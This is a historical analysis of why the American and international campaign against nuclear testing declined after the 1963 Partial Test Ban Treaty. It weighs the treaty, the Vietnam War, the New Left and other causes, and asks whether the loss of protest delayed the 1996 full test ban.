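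The main quarrel began in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The Socialists opposed tests by any country, while the Communists justified a socialist country's tests as self-defense. This argument threw the 1962 conference into chaos. In February 1963 the Socialist majority among the leaders voted to expel anyone who would not oppose all countries' tests, according to an article in the Chugoku Shimbun. On March 1 many of the executives resigned. *Why did the Japanese Antinuclear Movement Fail to Contribute to the Treaty*, a recent article about a later treaty, blames the movement's "self-destruction" on the Communist Party's political aims.

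Gensuikyo would probably have split in 1963 or soon afterward even without the treaty, but the treaty gave the two sides a new reason to quarrel in the week when the Hiroshima chapter was trying hardest to keep them together. It caused no similar quarrel in the United States, where the main groups all supported it. SANE's worst splits came over communism in 1960 and Vietnam in 1967.

### Would attention have faded anyway?

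All four explanations assume that the movement would have lasted longer without the treaty, but public attention often fades by itself. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, an essay on why Americans lose interest in public problems, argued that most major domestic problems go through an "issue-attention cycle". A problem leaps into prominence, stays there for a short time and then gradually loses the public's attention, usually before anyone has solved it. Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, lists Downs's five stages:

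1. The problem exists, but the public has not noticed it.
2. People discover it with alarm and are enthusiastic about solving it.
3. They realize how much real progress would cost.
4. Interest gradually declines.
5. The problem drops out of the center of attention.

The campaign against testing fits only part of this pattern. It began with alarm over fallout, and the problem of the weapons was still unsolved when people lost interest. But the campaign lasted a long time, nine years from the Bravo test to the treaty, and it revived when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. Interest in the United States also dropped abruptly, just after people had won something, whereas Downs expects interest to decline as people learn what progress would require. He was writing about domestic problems, where a foreign government cannot revive public alarm by testing a bomb. Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015)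 review the studies that have tested his cycle. Critics have faulted the cycle for neglecting how one issue can crowd out another and how new institutions can keep attention alive.

Hogwood found that the government's efforts to reorganize itself to deal with public problems peaked either at the same time as public concern or right after it. If treaties follow the same pattern, governments tend to sign them when concern is about to fall anyway. Concern over nuclear war had peaked in 1961 and 1962, so part of the movement's decline after 1963 would probably have happened even if the Moscow talks had failed.

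Meyer thinks movements rise and fall with what governments do, not simply because people tire of an issue. Experts who lose an argument inside the government appeal to the public, and protest grows when officials seem reckless or stop listening to their critics. When the government then makes a concession or reopens talks, it can look capable of managing the problem without having solved it, and marching seems less necessary. His account implies that moderates leave first, because they have the most faith in ordinary politics, leaving a smaller and less influential coalition. He adds that arms control has therefore "helped protect the arms race from political movements".

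This explains the timing better than Downs does, and the Pacific campaign supports it. Once France gave up open-air tests, two governments stepped back while Greenpeace and the island activists kept going. The Sentinel case supports it less well. Nixon's decision to move the bases ended the suburban opposition, but the experts, mostly moderates, kept fighting in the Senate and won more in the next three years than the marchers had.

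The best test of Meyer's idea would be membership and donation records from before and after a concession. Neither he nor Downs provides any, and the surviving figures for the 1960s are too sparse to substitute for them. The few available facts point against what his account implies. SANE, the most moderate of the large American groups, survived the treaty, while the Student Peace Union, whose members had thought SANE too timid, was gone within a year.

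## How much did Vietnam and other causes contribute?

Besides the effects of the treaty, Boyer lists several causes that might have weakened the movement even without it: the Vietnam War, a new student left with little respect for the older peace groups, the appeal of civilian nuclear power, and the theory that nuclear weapons prevent war. Wittner adds exhaustion. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton thought that people protect themselves from the prospect of nuclear war by ceasing to feel anything about it.

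A cause that took hold in 1965 cannot explain why the Student Peace Union collapsed in the spring of 1964, though it may explain why the movement stayed small for another decade.

### The Vietnam War

In mid-1964 the United States had about 16,000 soldiers in Vietnam. The major escalation began in February 1965, and the first teach-in against the war, at the University of Michigan, followed in March. Rabinowitch had complained about Americans' fading interest in nuclear weapons more than a year earlier.

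Some activists took up Vietnam before the war escalated. In September 1963 Students for a Democratic Society (SDS) wanted to protest a visit to Washington by Madame Nhu, the sister-in-law of South Vietnam's president. Many of its older members thought students cared only about problems at home, so SDS handed most of the work to the Student Peace Union. *Fall 1963 Spring 1964*, a chapter from a history of SDS, describes the union then as "reeling under factional disputes" and the thaw that followed the test ban, and "in need of a cause". The demonstration took place in October, and about 400 people also rallied at Michigan and 400 at Wisconsin. Vietnam gave the union a new cause after the treaty had helped to leave it without one.

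The war almost certainly contributed to the movement's decline after 1965. It killed people every day, the government was drafting young men to fight it, and television could film it. The political scientist Roy Licklider wrote in 1971 that many people once concerned about nuclear policy had turned to Vietnam, which removed much of the pressure on the government to change that policy. As late as January 1973, the Wall Street Journal remarked that even an attentive reader would hardly have noticed that a new round of missile talks had begun.

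But the war did not stop antinuclear protest entirely. The suburban protests against Sentinel, the largest American antinuclear protests of the quiet years, took place in late 1968 and early 1969, when opposition to the war was also near its height. The movement also did not recover as soon as the war ended. The last Americans left Saigon in April 1975, and a year later Norman Cousins wrote that "hardly anyone talks anymore" about nuclear stockpiles as the world's greatest problem. Organizations take time to rebuild, so a delay of a few years does not rule out Vietnam as a cause of the decline, but it suggests that there were others.

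### The end of the Student Peace Union

The Student Peace Union, which campaigned for a test ban, grew from about 100 members in 1959 to a peak of 3,500 in 1962. Boyer writes that 25 delegates came to its last convention and the union disbanded, but he doesn't mention that some of the younger members revived it. The original national organization did end in 1964. According to Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *Student Peace Union Records*, the Chicago headquarters closed that year and a new office opened in New York. The revived union kept chapters on a few campuses until it merged with another student group in 1967.

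In *Student Peace Union*, Altbach, a former national chairman of the union, writes that it ended because campus activism had gone in other directions and its leaders felt unequal to the task. A longer account, which the Swarthmore collection copies from Wikipedia, calls the treaty a "mixed blessing" because protest against nuclear war had been so much of the union's identity. It also says that the young socialists who held many of the top positions fought over whether to work inside the Democratic Party or seek a separate labor party, and over when to support peace candidates. A plan to merge with Student SANE, SANE's former campus branch, fell through.

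Student Activism's *The Campus Antiwar Movement That Came Before Vietnam* (2013) holds that many of the union's 3,500 members went into civil rights work, campus organizing or SDS. SDS cannot have taken most of them at the time. It grew from 610 members in October 1963 to almost a thousand by the end of the school year, so even if every recruit had come from the union, they would have made up only about a ninth of the union's peak membership. Formal membership understates how many students took part in either group. Still, most of the union's members must have moved to civil rights or local causes or left activism, and nobody counted them.

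### SANE from 1960 to 1969

SANE lasted through the whole period, so its records show how one organization's priorities changed. Its first crisis, the expulsion of communists in 1960, had nothing to do with the treaty or Vietnam. Cousins privately assured Senator Dodd that SANE would rid itself of any taint of disloyalty, and the board announced that SANE was a "deliberately autocratic organization" that could watch its membership closely. Pauling and the veteran pacifist A. J. Muste resigned, and many members of the student branch moved to the Student Peace Union.

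The purge damaged SANE, but the wider movement grew for the next two years. Independent campus groups multiplied, 2,000 people marched for peace in San Francisco in October 1960, and Women Strike for Peace formed the following year. The expulsions therefore do not explain the collapse of 1963 and 1964. They may have made recovery harder, because SANE had lost its ties to the students who might have replaced its older members.

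Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *SANE, Inc. Records*, a catalog of the group's archive, lists its newspaper advertisements by date. The list gives a rough picture of how much SANE was campaigning, and about what:

| Year | Dated advertisements | Subjects, judging by the titles |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 5 | Test ban talks, the summit, defense |
| 1961 | 6 | Testing, Berlin |
| 1962 | 9 | Testing, milk, Cuba |
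| 1963 | 2 | Strontium-90 in teeth, the Senate vote |
| 1964 | 2 | Nuclear weapons |
| 1965 | 2 | Vietnam, World War III |
| 1966 | 2 | A march on Washington, the government's credibility |
| 1967 | 1 | Vietnam |
| 1968 | 1 | The election |
| 1969 | 1 | Vietnam and probably missile defense |

SANE ran nine advertisements in 1962, the last on October 28, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, and only one in the nine months before the treaty. The archive may not have kept every advertisement, and the catalog files local ones separately, but the drop is large. SANE's advertising slowed before the treaty and long before the escalation in Vietnam, at about the time that polls showed fear of war falling.

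SANE seems to have spent the year after the treaty looking for a new purpose. The Harvard Crimson (1963) reported in November that Benjamin Spock and the Harvard historian H. Stuart Hughes would probably become its co-chairmen. SANE also considered merging with the United World Federalists, who wanted a world government. Its two 1964 advertisements were still about nuclear weapons, though it had begun to distribute literature on Vietnam. On February 19, 1965, the month the war escalated, it published an advertisement headed "Vietnam: America must decide".

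SANE drew larger crowds against the Vietnam War than it had for a test ban. About 35,000 people joined its march on Washington on November 27, 1965, according to a letter to supporters from Chicago SANE (1966), compared with 20,000 at its Madison Square Garden rally in 1960. SANE had found a new audience, but its nuclear work shrank.

Its leaders regretted this. Robert Cleland, who signed the Chicago letter, complained that the war had "diverted attention from some equally dangerous matters". He named the spread of nuclear weapons, antimissile systems and a full test ban, among others. He promised that SANE would keep raising these issues, but he was also asking for money, because the branch had "the slimmest of budgets".

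SANE's national board discussed disarmament and testing only briefly in July 1966, when they came ninth on its agenda. According to the minutes, the board acknowledged that they needed continued attention, but held that Vietnam "must receive the major emphasis until the war is ended". Donald Keys, the executive director, had written the month before that SANE would much rather work on disarmament. "But is there any choice?" he asked. He thought major progress on anything else was unrealistic until the war was over. This is the best evidence that Vietnam weakened antinuclear work, because it shows that people who still cared about nuclear weapons decided in writing to give Vietnam priority.

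The war then divided SANE. Spock and other leaders increasingly tied it to the radical wing of the antiwar movement, and the dispute became public at the National Conference for a New Politics in Chicago in September 1967. Keys resigned, as did Cousins, the founder who had carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. Spock, the doctor whose image had promoted SANE's cause, left soon afterward.

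SANE had not completely abandoned nuclear weapons as an issue when it dropped "Nuclear" from its name in 1969. On March 24 of that year, ten days after Nixon announced the Safeguard missile defense system, it ran an advertisement that began "From the people who brought you Vietnam", probably an attack on Safeguard. The physicist David Inglis led a short-lived splinter group, the Committee for Nuclear Responsibility, that tried to do the work he thought SANE should have been doing.

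### Women Strike for Peace in 1964

Women Strike for Peace also kept campaigning against nuclear weapons after the treaty. On March 4, 1964, nearly 400 of its members picketed the White House with a 750-foot banner made of dish towels and covered with thousands of signatures. They demanded peace in Vietnam and nuclear disarmament, according to *Dish towel demonstration for peace*, which quotes a Washington Post report from the time.

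Women Strike for Peace's main nuclear target was the proposed multilateral force, a fleet of ships armed with nuclear missiles that several NATO countries would own and crew together. The women feared that it would spread nuclear weapons to more countries. SANE drafted an advertisement on the same subject late that year. The issue was serious, but few parents could see what it had to do with them. In 1962 the women had campaigned with the slogan "Pure Milk Not Poison", but two years later they were handing out a brochure called *Some Questions and Answers on the Multi-lateral Force* (1964).

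By 1964, Women Strike for Peace was focusing as much on Vietnam as on disarmament, according to the Jewish Women's Archive's *Women strike for peace*. Robinson writes that the war became the group's major concern after the treaty, and that the group later took up women's liberation, racism and poverty, although some of its leaders never stopped working to end nuclear tests. This group, too, began turning to Vietnam before the war escalated, while it was still looking for a nuclear demand to replace the test ban.

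### The New Left and the older peace groups

Boyer argues that the New Left's break with the older peace groups was a separate cause of decline, with roots in the early 1960s. The New Left was the loose student movement of that decade, and SDS was its largest organization. SANE worked through advertisements, famous sponsors and contacts in Washington. Students wanted marches and a say in decisions, and SANE was not eager for their help. One of its leaders admitted that on arms control "we weren't looking for help from the youthful polloi".

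SDS did the opposite of SANE on almost every point. Because SANE had expelled communists, SDS refused to exclude anyone, and it let its chapters run themselves "to the point of chaos", in Boyer's words. It took its methods from the civil rights movement. In 1963 and 1964, with money from the United Auto Workers, it sent organizers into poor neighborhoods to help residents fight for what they wanted, and they cared much more about garbage collection than about the arms race.

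This turn began in the fall of 1963, before the escalation in Vietnam, so it fits the first year of decline better than the war does. Todd Gitlin, the clearest example, had helped lead the 5,000 students who went to Washington in February 1962 to oppose testing, and by the fall of 1963 he was president of SDS.

Despite the timing, the treaty did influence the New Left. SDS had cited it as a reason to trust officials to avoid nuclear war, which freed SDS to work on other things. SDS did not drop the subject at once. *Fall 1964*, from the same history, mentions a "revivified" Peace Research and Education Project a year later. SDS was also still too small for its decisions to have emptied the movement in 1963, though they may have affected the students who led it.

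The break probably mattered more later. By 1968 SDS had about 7,000 national members and perhaps 40,000 people in local branches, few of whom took much interest in nuclear weapons. The physicist I. I. Rabi found in the late 1960s that students did not see the bomb as a unique danger. "They kept spouting that society was corrupt," he said. The writer Theodore Roszak, who had belonged to the earlier peace movement, mocked groups like SANE for their "absurd shallowness and conformism". Keys wrote on leaving SANE that the two sides were "by their nature incompatible". In 1969 a Maoist party that had welcomed China's bomb in effect took over the national SDS.

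Some historians see more continuity between the anti-nuclear and antiwar movements than Boyer does. Many antiwar activists had learned to organize in the test ban campaign, and Women Strike for Peace worked in both movements. But although people and skills carried over, the focus on nuclear weapons was largely lost.

### Britain and the Easter marches

The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) was in trouble well before the treaty. Its best hope of getting Britain to give up nuclear weapons was the Labour Party, whose annual conference voted for that policy in 1960. The party's leaders fought the decision, and the 1961 conference reversed it. Bertrand Russell had meanwhile resigned as CND's president to lead a campaign of civil disobedience, which split the movement over tactics. By the end of 1961 CND could still draw large crowds, but it had lost Labour's support for its policy.

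Nigel Young, writing about Britain, says that CND and similar groups faded "when they were overshadowed" by protests against the war in Indochina. Britain sent no combat troops to Vietnam and drafted nobody to fight there. If Young is right, the war drew activists away even where it did not threaten them personally, which supports Boyer's view that they were drawn partly by the war's moral urgency.

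Turnout at the Easter marches was highest in 1964, about eight months after the treaty was signed, which is evidence against the idea that the treaty quickly demobilized people everywhere. *The Nuclear Threat Ignored* attributes the later collapse to the politics and culture of the late 1960s, which it calls "hard on antinuclear protest". The march totals combine 20 countries, so they do not show whether Britain's movement grew. But because the movement peaked later outside the United States than within it, its decline there overlapped much more with the Vietnam War.

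### Exhaustion

Wittner writes that some activists, tired after a decade of struggle, retreated into private life, but he gives no figures. This is plausible for people who had been active since the Bravo test in 1954 or had joined SANE in 1957. It fits poorly for the students, most of whom had been active for three or four years at most, and for the women strikers, whose group was less than two years old when the treaty was signed.

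If exhaustion caused the decline, it should also have hurt other kinds of protest, yet SANE brought 35,000 people to Washington two years after the treaty, and its staff and board worked on Vietnam for years. Some of those marchers were new, however, and nobody knows how many test ban veterans had stopped campaigning by then. It is also hard to tell tired campaigners from satisfied ones, because someone who had spent six years on the test ban had an obvious moment to stop when the Senate approved it, whether or not they were worn out.

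### Nuclear power and deterrence theory

Boyer thinks that enthusiasm for civilian nuclear power eased people's fear of the bomb. Glenn Seaborg of the Atomic Energy Commission promised cheap power, medical wonders and plentiful food. In 1967 he gave a speech called "Need We Fear Our Nuclear Future?" and answered no without mentioning weapons. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter wrote in 1968 that hopes for nuclear energy had been an "emotional counterweight" to the thought of destruction.

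The timing makes the promotion of peaceful nuclear power an unlikely cause of the movement's collapse. President Eisenhower launched the Atoms for Peace program in 1953, and it did not prevent the fallout scare that began the next year. The first American nuclear power plant opened in 1957, at the start of the campaign against testing. The industry gained momentum only in the mid-1960s, when the movement had already shrunk, and by 1973 the country had 37 plants. The publicity may have helped to keep people calm, but Boyer's evidence for that comes mostly from its promoters, and he cites no polls showing that people who liked nuclear power worried less about nuclear war.

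Deterrence theory, which holds that neither side will dare to start a war while the other can strike back, could reassure people more directly. It implies that the stockpiles exist to prevent their own use and that the arms race should eventually end in a stable tie. The political scientist Bernard Brodie set out its main ideas in 1946 and Wohlstetter developed them in the 1950s, but the government did not publicize the theory widely until around 1967, when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara made "Assured Destruction" the basis of American policy. Business Week wrote the following year that living with the bomb had become "less frightening than it once seemed".

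Boyer's argument has a gap, because he also says that nuclear strategy had become the property of a small group of experts and that the public had "only the dimmest awareness" of what they were debating. People cannot take much comfort from a theory they have hardly heard of. Both claims could be true if the public picked up the conclusion, that the weapons were there to keep the peace, without following the reasoning. Complexity may also have discouraged protest, because people who feel unqualified to argue with experts are less likely to try. The political scientist Hans Morgenthau complained in the mid-1960s that the great questions of nuclear strategy could not even be "the object of meaningful debate".

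The theory also faced moral criticism. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council condemned any act of war aimed at destroying whole cities, and Catholic writers went on to ask whether a government could morally threaten such an act in order to prevent it. Such criticism had been stronger in the 1950s and early 1960s, and Boyer says it weakened after 1963. The theory's easy acceptance therefore seems partly a result of the movement's decline, since fewer people were left to argue against it.

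### Psychic numbing

Lifton had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima and concluded that many had carried on by shutting off their feelings, which he called "psychic numbing". In a 1964 article and in his book *Death in Life* (1968), he applied the idea to everyone living under the threat of nuclear war. He argued that people usually come to terms with their own deaths by expecting something of themselves to live on in their children, their work or nature. A nuclear war could destroy all of these, and nobody can face that prospect every day, so people deaden their feelings about it and go on as usual.

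Boyer accepts Lifton's idea of numbing as a description but not as an explanation of the decline, because it cannot account for change. Americans lived under the same threat in 1961 and 1962, when the movement was growing fastest, as in 1966, when it had almost disappeared. If anything, Lifton's idea implies that numbing should have been strongest when the danger felt closest. Boyer makes the same objection to blaming the Pentagon and its contractors, which had money and influence throughout these years while protest rose and fell.

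A defender of Lifton could answer that people had only suppressed their fear. When a power failure blacked out the Northeast on November 9, 1965, many people assumed that a nuclear war had begun. This suggests that they still expected one at some level, which fits the polls showing that beliefs about nuclear war hardly changed. But if both silence and panic count as evidence for the theory, it cannot predict when people will protest. Numbing is more useful for explaining why most Americans who feared nuclear war never joined the movement, before or after the treaty.

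### Weighing the causes

| Cause | When it took hold | American collapse of 1963–64 | Quiet from 1965 to the mid-1970s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty | August 1963 | Fits closely | Fits, since American tests stayed underground |
| Less fear of war after the Cuban missile crisis | Late 1962 | Fits, and SANE's advertising fell at the same time | Fits in part, because fear of war returned in 1965 |
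| Vietnam | 1965, earlier for a few groups | Too late for most of it | Fits closely, and SANE's minutes confirm it |
| Civil rights and the New Left | 1960 to 1963 | Fits for student leaders | Fits for students generally |
| Exhaustion | Unknown | Possible for older activists | Doubtful, since many worked against the war |
| Civilian nuclear power | Mid-1960s | Too late | Possible, on thin evidence |
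| Deterrence theory | Widely publicized around 1967 | Too late | Possible |
| Psychic numbing | Since 1945 | Cannot explain a change | Explains low participation at any time |

Judging by these dates, the American movement collapsed in 1963 and 1964 mainly because of the treaty, the easing of fear that came before it, and the pull of civil rights on students. Vietnam best explains why the surviving groups did not then rebuild their nuclear work, since they chose to oppose the war instead. The International Disarmament Institute's *Nuclear Freeze Campaign, 1970s-1980s* similarly concludes that the treaty and the war together took away SANE's momentum.

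It is harder to say how much each cause contributed. Without the war, SANE might have recovered, but in 1964 it was running two advertisements a year and considering a merger. Without the treaty, it would have had both open-air tests and a war to protest, and it might still have put Vietnam first. Leaders who moved to new causes in 1963 may have done so because the treaty reassured them, because civil rights was more urgent, or because they were tired of their own organizations. Most of them left no record of their reasons.

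Australia and New Zealand come closest to a natural test of whether the Vietnam War drew people away from anti-nuclear protest. Both sent troops to Vietnam, and people in both protested against fallout from the French tests. But the protests peaked in 1972 and 1973, after both countries had brought their combat troops home, so they do not show whether people would have marched against fallout while the war still held their attention.

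## Did the loss of public pressure delay a full test ban?

The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests, which campaigners also wanted to ban. Governments did not agree to ban them until 1996, after the United States alone had carried out more than 700 further tests. Critics argue that the treaty's success caused this delay. In their view, ending most fallout removed people's main reason to care about testing, so governments could test underground without public pressure and had no reason to agree to a full ban.

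The collapse of the American movement mostly supports the claim about public concern. However, *The Politics of Failure* (Graham 1989), a dissertation based on more than 500 American opinion polls, found that attitudes toward arms control were fairly stable. About twice as many people knew about nuclear weapons as knew about arms control talks or agreements. Americans who had wanted a full ban probably still wanted one after 1963, but few would have noticed that nobody was seriously negotiating it. Whether their silence caused the delay depends on what governments did next and why.

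### A promise and a ceiling

The preamble to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to get them, recalls the 1963 promise to seek an end to all tests. The Arms Control Association lists this promise among the treaty's obligations, but the binding articles commit the nuclear powers only to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. They set no date for a test ban.

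According to the National Security Archive, no American administration made a serious attempt to revive the full ban until Jimmy Carter's. Under Nixon, senior Pentagon officials insisted that national security required testing. The Soviet Union kept asking for a full ban, and Nixon answered with a limit on the size of underground explosions. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 set that limit at 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. In 1976 the Ford administration added a companion treaty for peaceful nuclear explosions. Neither treaty entered into force until 1990, after the two sides agreed on stricter verification.

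The charge fits these years well, because officials who wanted to keep testing faced little public opposition and a ceiling of 150 kilotons still let them develop most of the warheads they wanted. But Moscow's demand for a full ban may not have been a real opportunity. Khrushchev had also wanted a full ban in 1963 while refusing inspections, and Moscow could safely ask for one if it expected the other side to reject it.

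### Carter's talks, 1977 to 1980

Carter thought a limit on yields was irrelevant and wanted an "early and instant end" to testing, though he had no mass movement behind him. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that a major motive, for his administration and earlier ones, was to discourage other countries from building bombs. India had tested its first in 1974. The talks between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain are therefore evidence against the view that governments pursue a full ban only under mass public pressure.

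Opposition inside the American government was strong from the start. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980), a declassified chronology, records that in March 1977 the Chiefs told the defense secretary a full ban was not in the country's best interests at that time. They worried about its effect on military capabilities. The Energy Department, which ran the weapons laboratories, and many members of Congress also opposed a full ban.

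In *Banning nuclear tests*, an article on the administration's "cold feet", Kincade describes how the opponents' main argument shifted during the talks from whether the United States could catch the Soviet Union cheating to whether American warheads would stay reliable without tests. Better seismographs could answer the worry about cheating but not the one about reliability. Kincade also cites doubts among scientists, vigorous lobbying and fear that the Senate would reject a treaty. The inspection dispute had become only one of several reasons to keep testing.

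Verification was still a problem in the late 1970s. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1977–1980, Volume XXVI*, the official documentary history, covers Soviet resistance to on-site inspections, British objections to hosting seismic stations, and American suspicions that Soviet tests had exceeded the 1974 limit. The negotiators still made substantial progress before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 wrecked U.S.-Soviet relations.

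A strong movement could not have kept Soviet troops out of Afghanistan, but it might have helped these talks earlier. They had already lasted more than two years by the time of the invasion, and Carter's doubts about the Senate had helped to slow them. Graham's finding that government leaders usually mistake the opinions of politically active people for those of the public suggests one way in which pressure might have helped. By the late 1970s opponents of a ban were lobbying hard and it had few active supporters, so Carter's advisers could easily have overestimated how many voters opposed it.

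### How the tests stopped

In July 1982 President Reagan set aside a full test ban as a "long-term" goal. His administration cited the difficulty of verification, but according to Science for Peace, the geophysicists Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden were arguing by the early 1980s that on-site inspections were no longer necessary.

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing in 1985, partly because leaders of an international physicians' group had appealed to him personally. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed after eighteen months. In 1988 six governments outside the two alliances asked for a conference to extend the 1963 treaty to underground tests. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)* notes strong American opposition. The conference met in January 1991 but did not change the treaty, because each of the three original parties had a veto.

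Protest was more effective in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had tested near Semipalatinsk for forty years. In February 1989 the poet Olzhas Suleimenov founded the Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement against the tests. It held meetings and demonstrations in many Soviet cities, and the authorities had to cancel 11 of the 18 tests planned for that year. The site closed in August 1991. The link between protest and policy is unusually clear in this case, though Moscow was also losing control of its republics, and the closure came days after a failed coup.

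In October 1991 Gorbachev announced another halt to Soviet testing, for one year. That month, members of Congress who had been working with American disarmament groups introduced a bill for a matching American halt. The Senate passed a version in September 1992 by 55 votes to 40, and President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed it. The law stopped testing for nine months, required negotiations on a full ban, and prohibited American tests after September 1996 unless another country tested. In an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST, 2016), one of the American negotiators called it "a very odd piece of legislation". The United States held its last test on September 23, 1992, before the law took effect.

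President Clinton had promised to support a full ban, but in April 1993 campaigners found a draft plan to resume testing and replace the full ban with a treaty allowing explosions of up to one kiloton. The Washington Post published the story, disarmament groups bought advertisements headed "Don't Blow It Bill", and 38 senators and 159 representatives signed letters against the plan. In July Clinton extended the halt in testing. Two years later the Pentagon backed a limit of 500 tons. Campaigners again organized letters from Congress, more than 35,000 people called or wrote to the White House, and in August 1995 Clinton chose a ban on nuclear explosions of any size.

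In 1974, as in the other two cases, officials who wanted to keep testing proposed a limit on yields instead of a complete ban. The limit became the treaty in 1974, when the movement was near its lowest point, but campaigners defeated it the other two times, when they were organized and had allies in Congress. This is good evidence that the lack of public pressure mattered in 1974, but other things had changed too. By 1993 the Soviet Union no longer existed, American testing had already stopped, and even the Energy Department favored extending the halt.

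Negotiations on the full ban began in Geneva in January 1994. India blocked agreement there in August 1996, so Australia took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which approved it in September by 158 votes to 3. The treaty has not entered into force because it still needs ratification by the United States and several other countries.

The American failure to ratify a full test ban shows that favorable opinion achieves little by itself. Graham had concluded from cases up to 1980 that the political system acts on a policy when 70 to 79 percent of the public supports it. In a May 1998 poll, 73 percent of Americans wanted the Senate to approve the full ban. In October 1999 the Senate rejected it, with 48 votes in favor, 19 short of the two-thirds it needed. Opponents had spent months lobbying undecided Republicans, while Clinton began a high-profile effort only days before the vote.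 Graham also thought the influence of opinion depended on how skillfully each side used it. Public opinion similarly lacked organized effort behind it after 1963, when Americans kept their views but most of the organizations pressing for a ban shrank or turned their attention to the Vietnam War.

### Did progress follow protest?

Wittner makes the broadest claim for the influence of protest. The Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb* summarizes his account of three waves of antinuclear activism, whose peaks match periods of more vigorous government action. In a 2004 essay, *The Power of Protest*, he likens a history of nuclear restraint that omits the movement to a history of civil rights laws that omits the civil rights movement. If he is right, progress toward a test ban should have been slower in the quiet years after 1963 than in years of strong protest.

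| Date | Action on testing | Protest at the time | Soviet-American relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Three governments halt tests | Growing quickly | Tense |
| 1963 | Partial ban | Strong, though past its American peak | Improving after the Cuban missile crisis |
| 1974 | Limit of 150 kilotons | Very weak in the United States | Détente |
| 1977–80 | Talks on a full ban fail | Weak, then reviving | Worsening |
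| 1982 | Reagan sets the full ban aside | At its height | Hostile |
| 1985–87 | The Soviet Union halts tests alone | Strong | Starting to improve |
| 1991–92 | Soviet and American tests stop | Smaller, with effective lobbying | Cold War ending |
| 1993–96 | Full ban negotiated | Mostly lobbying, plus anger at French tests | Much friendlier |

Public pressure and progress toward a full ban match only loosely. Reagan shelved the ban one month after some 750,000 people had gathered in New York to protest against the arms race. The ban came long after the largest protests, and Wittner himself writes that the movement began to decline in the late 1980s. Relations with Moscow fit the record somewhat better, since worsening relations ended the talks of 1980 and the end of the Cold War made those of the 1990s much easier. But they do not explain everything either. The 1958 halt in testing came at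 a tense time, and War on the Rocks, looking at a wider range of agreements, finds that arms control is possible in both good and bad conditions.

Wittner could answer that protest works slowly. The marches of the early 1980s built organizations, which formed a test ban coalition in 1985 and lobbied Congress for the 1992 law. This is plausible, and the same people were often involved. But if a protest can take ten years to have an effect, almost any treaty will come after one, and the match between peaks in protest and changes in policy is much weaker evidence that protest caused the changes.

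Officials' own words support his case better than the timing does. His essay for Foreign Policy In Focus quotes Eisenhower telling weapons scientists that the country could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms", and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warning that political losses from testing would outweigh "the slight military gains". Both men disliked the public pressure and had no reason to overstate the protesters' influence, so their private complaints are good evidence that it contributed to the 1958 halt. They were also responding to a Soviet announcement and to worried allies.

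Wittner cites McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, who said that the 1963 treaty "was achieved primarily by world opinion". He also cites the minutes of a November 1961 meeting at which Kennedy doubted that the country could ever test in Nevada again "for domestic political reasons". Kennedy must have meant open-air tests, because underground tests had resumed in Nevada two months earlier. His remark shows that open-air testing was the politically difficult kind. This supports the charge that moving tests underground removed most of the political difficulty, but it also shows that underground tests faced little of it even before the treaty.

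The historian David Patterson and the retired negotiator Stan Riveles, commenting on Wittner's book, agreed that the movement had influence but thought Wittner had overstated it. Patterson called the movement one of several important factors and said most leaders were fairly pragmatic about nuclear weapons. Riveles recalled that he and his colleagues responded to the movement every day but also tried to win over the public. Officials who shape opinion can sometimes calm protest without changing much, as Nixon did when he moved the Sentinel missile bases out of the suburbs.

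### Was a full ban possible in 1963?

The loss of public pressure could have delayed a full test ban only if one was possible before 1996. The best chance may have come three years before the 1963 treaty. In February 1960, Eisenhower proposed reaching a full ban in stages, starting with all but the smaller underground tests, and Khrushchev responded well after some changes to the proposal. The two men were due to meet in Paris in May, and the Arms Control Association thinks an agreement was likely. But on May 1 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed. Protest was growing quickly at the time but had no influence over the flight.

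By 1963 a deal on the number of inspections would not have been enough to secure a full ban, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff had other objections and could probably have blocked one in the Senate. They supported even the partial treaty only on the condition of aggressive underground testing, which a full ban would have prohibited. Burr and Montford write that pressure for tests on both sides of the Cold War had already ended the moratorium and shaped the 1963 treaty.

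Scoville (1977) says that Kennedy had to allow extensive underground testing to win wide support for the 1963 treaty. He thought hopes that the treaty would be a useful step toward controlling nuclear weapons were "rapidly dashed", and that it was at best an environmental agreement. A full ban was probably out of reach in 1963, and this concession made one harder to get later because it gave the laboratories a political guarantee of work.

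The campaign was much stronger before 1963 than afterward, and it still won only a partial ban, so losing that pressure cannot be the main reason governments failed to agree on banning underground tests for the next 33 years. The military's objections and the hostility between the superpowers existed before the movement shrank. The loss probably did the most damage in the 1970s, when Nixon could substitute a high limit on the size of tests for a ban with little public argument, and Carter faced organized opponents without much organized support. A stronger movement might have produced a lower limit in 1974 or a finished treaty by the end of 1979. The Senate might still have rejected that treaty, as it rejected the full test ban treaty in 1999 under much better conditions.

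### The first-step argument

Defenders of the 1963 treaty say it should get credit for what followed. Wittner regrets the lost pressure, but he also thinks the treaty's most important effect was to prove that nuclear agreements were feasible.

The 1963 treaty contributed to the full ban in one clear way. The promise in its preamble to seek an end to all nuclear tests was repeated in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which was due to expire after 25 years unless its members extended it. When more than 180 countries met in 1995 to decide, the nuclear powers wanted an unlimited extension. They got it, and the conference called for a full test ban by 1996. The promise had required almost nothing of governments in 1963, but it became useful once countries without nuclear weapons could bargain over the extension.

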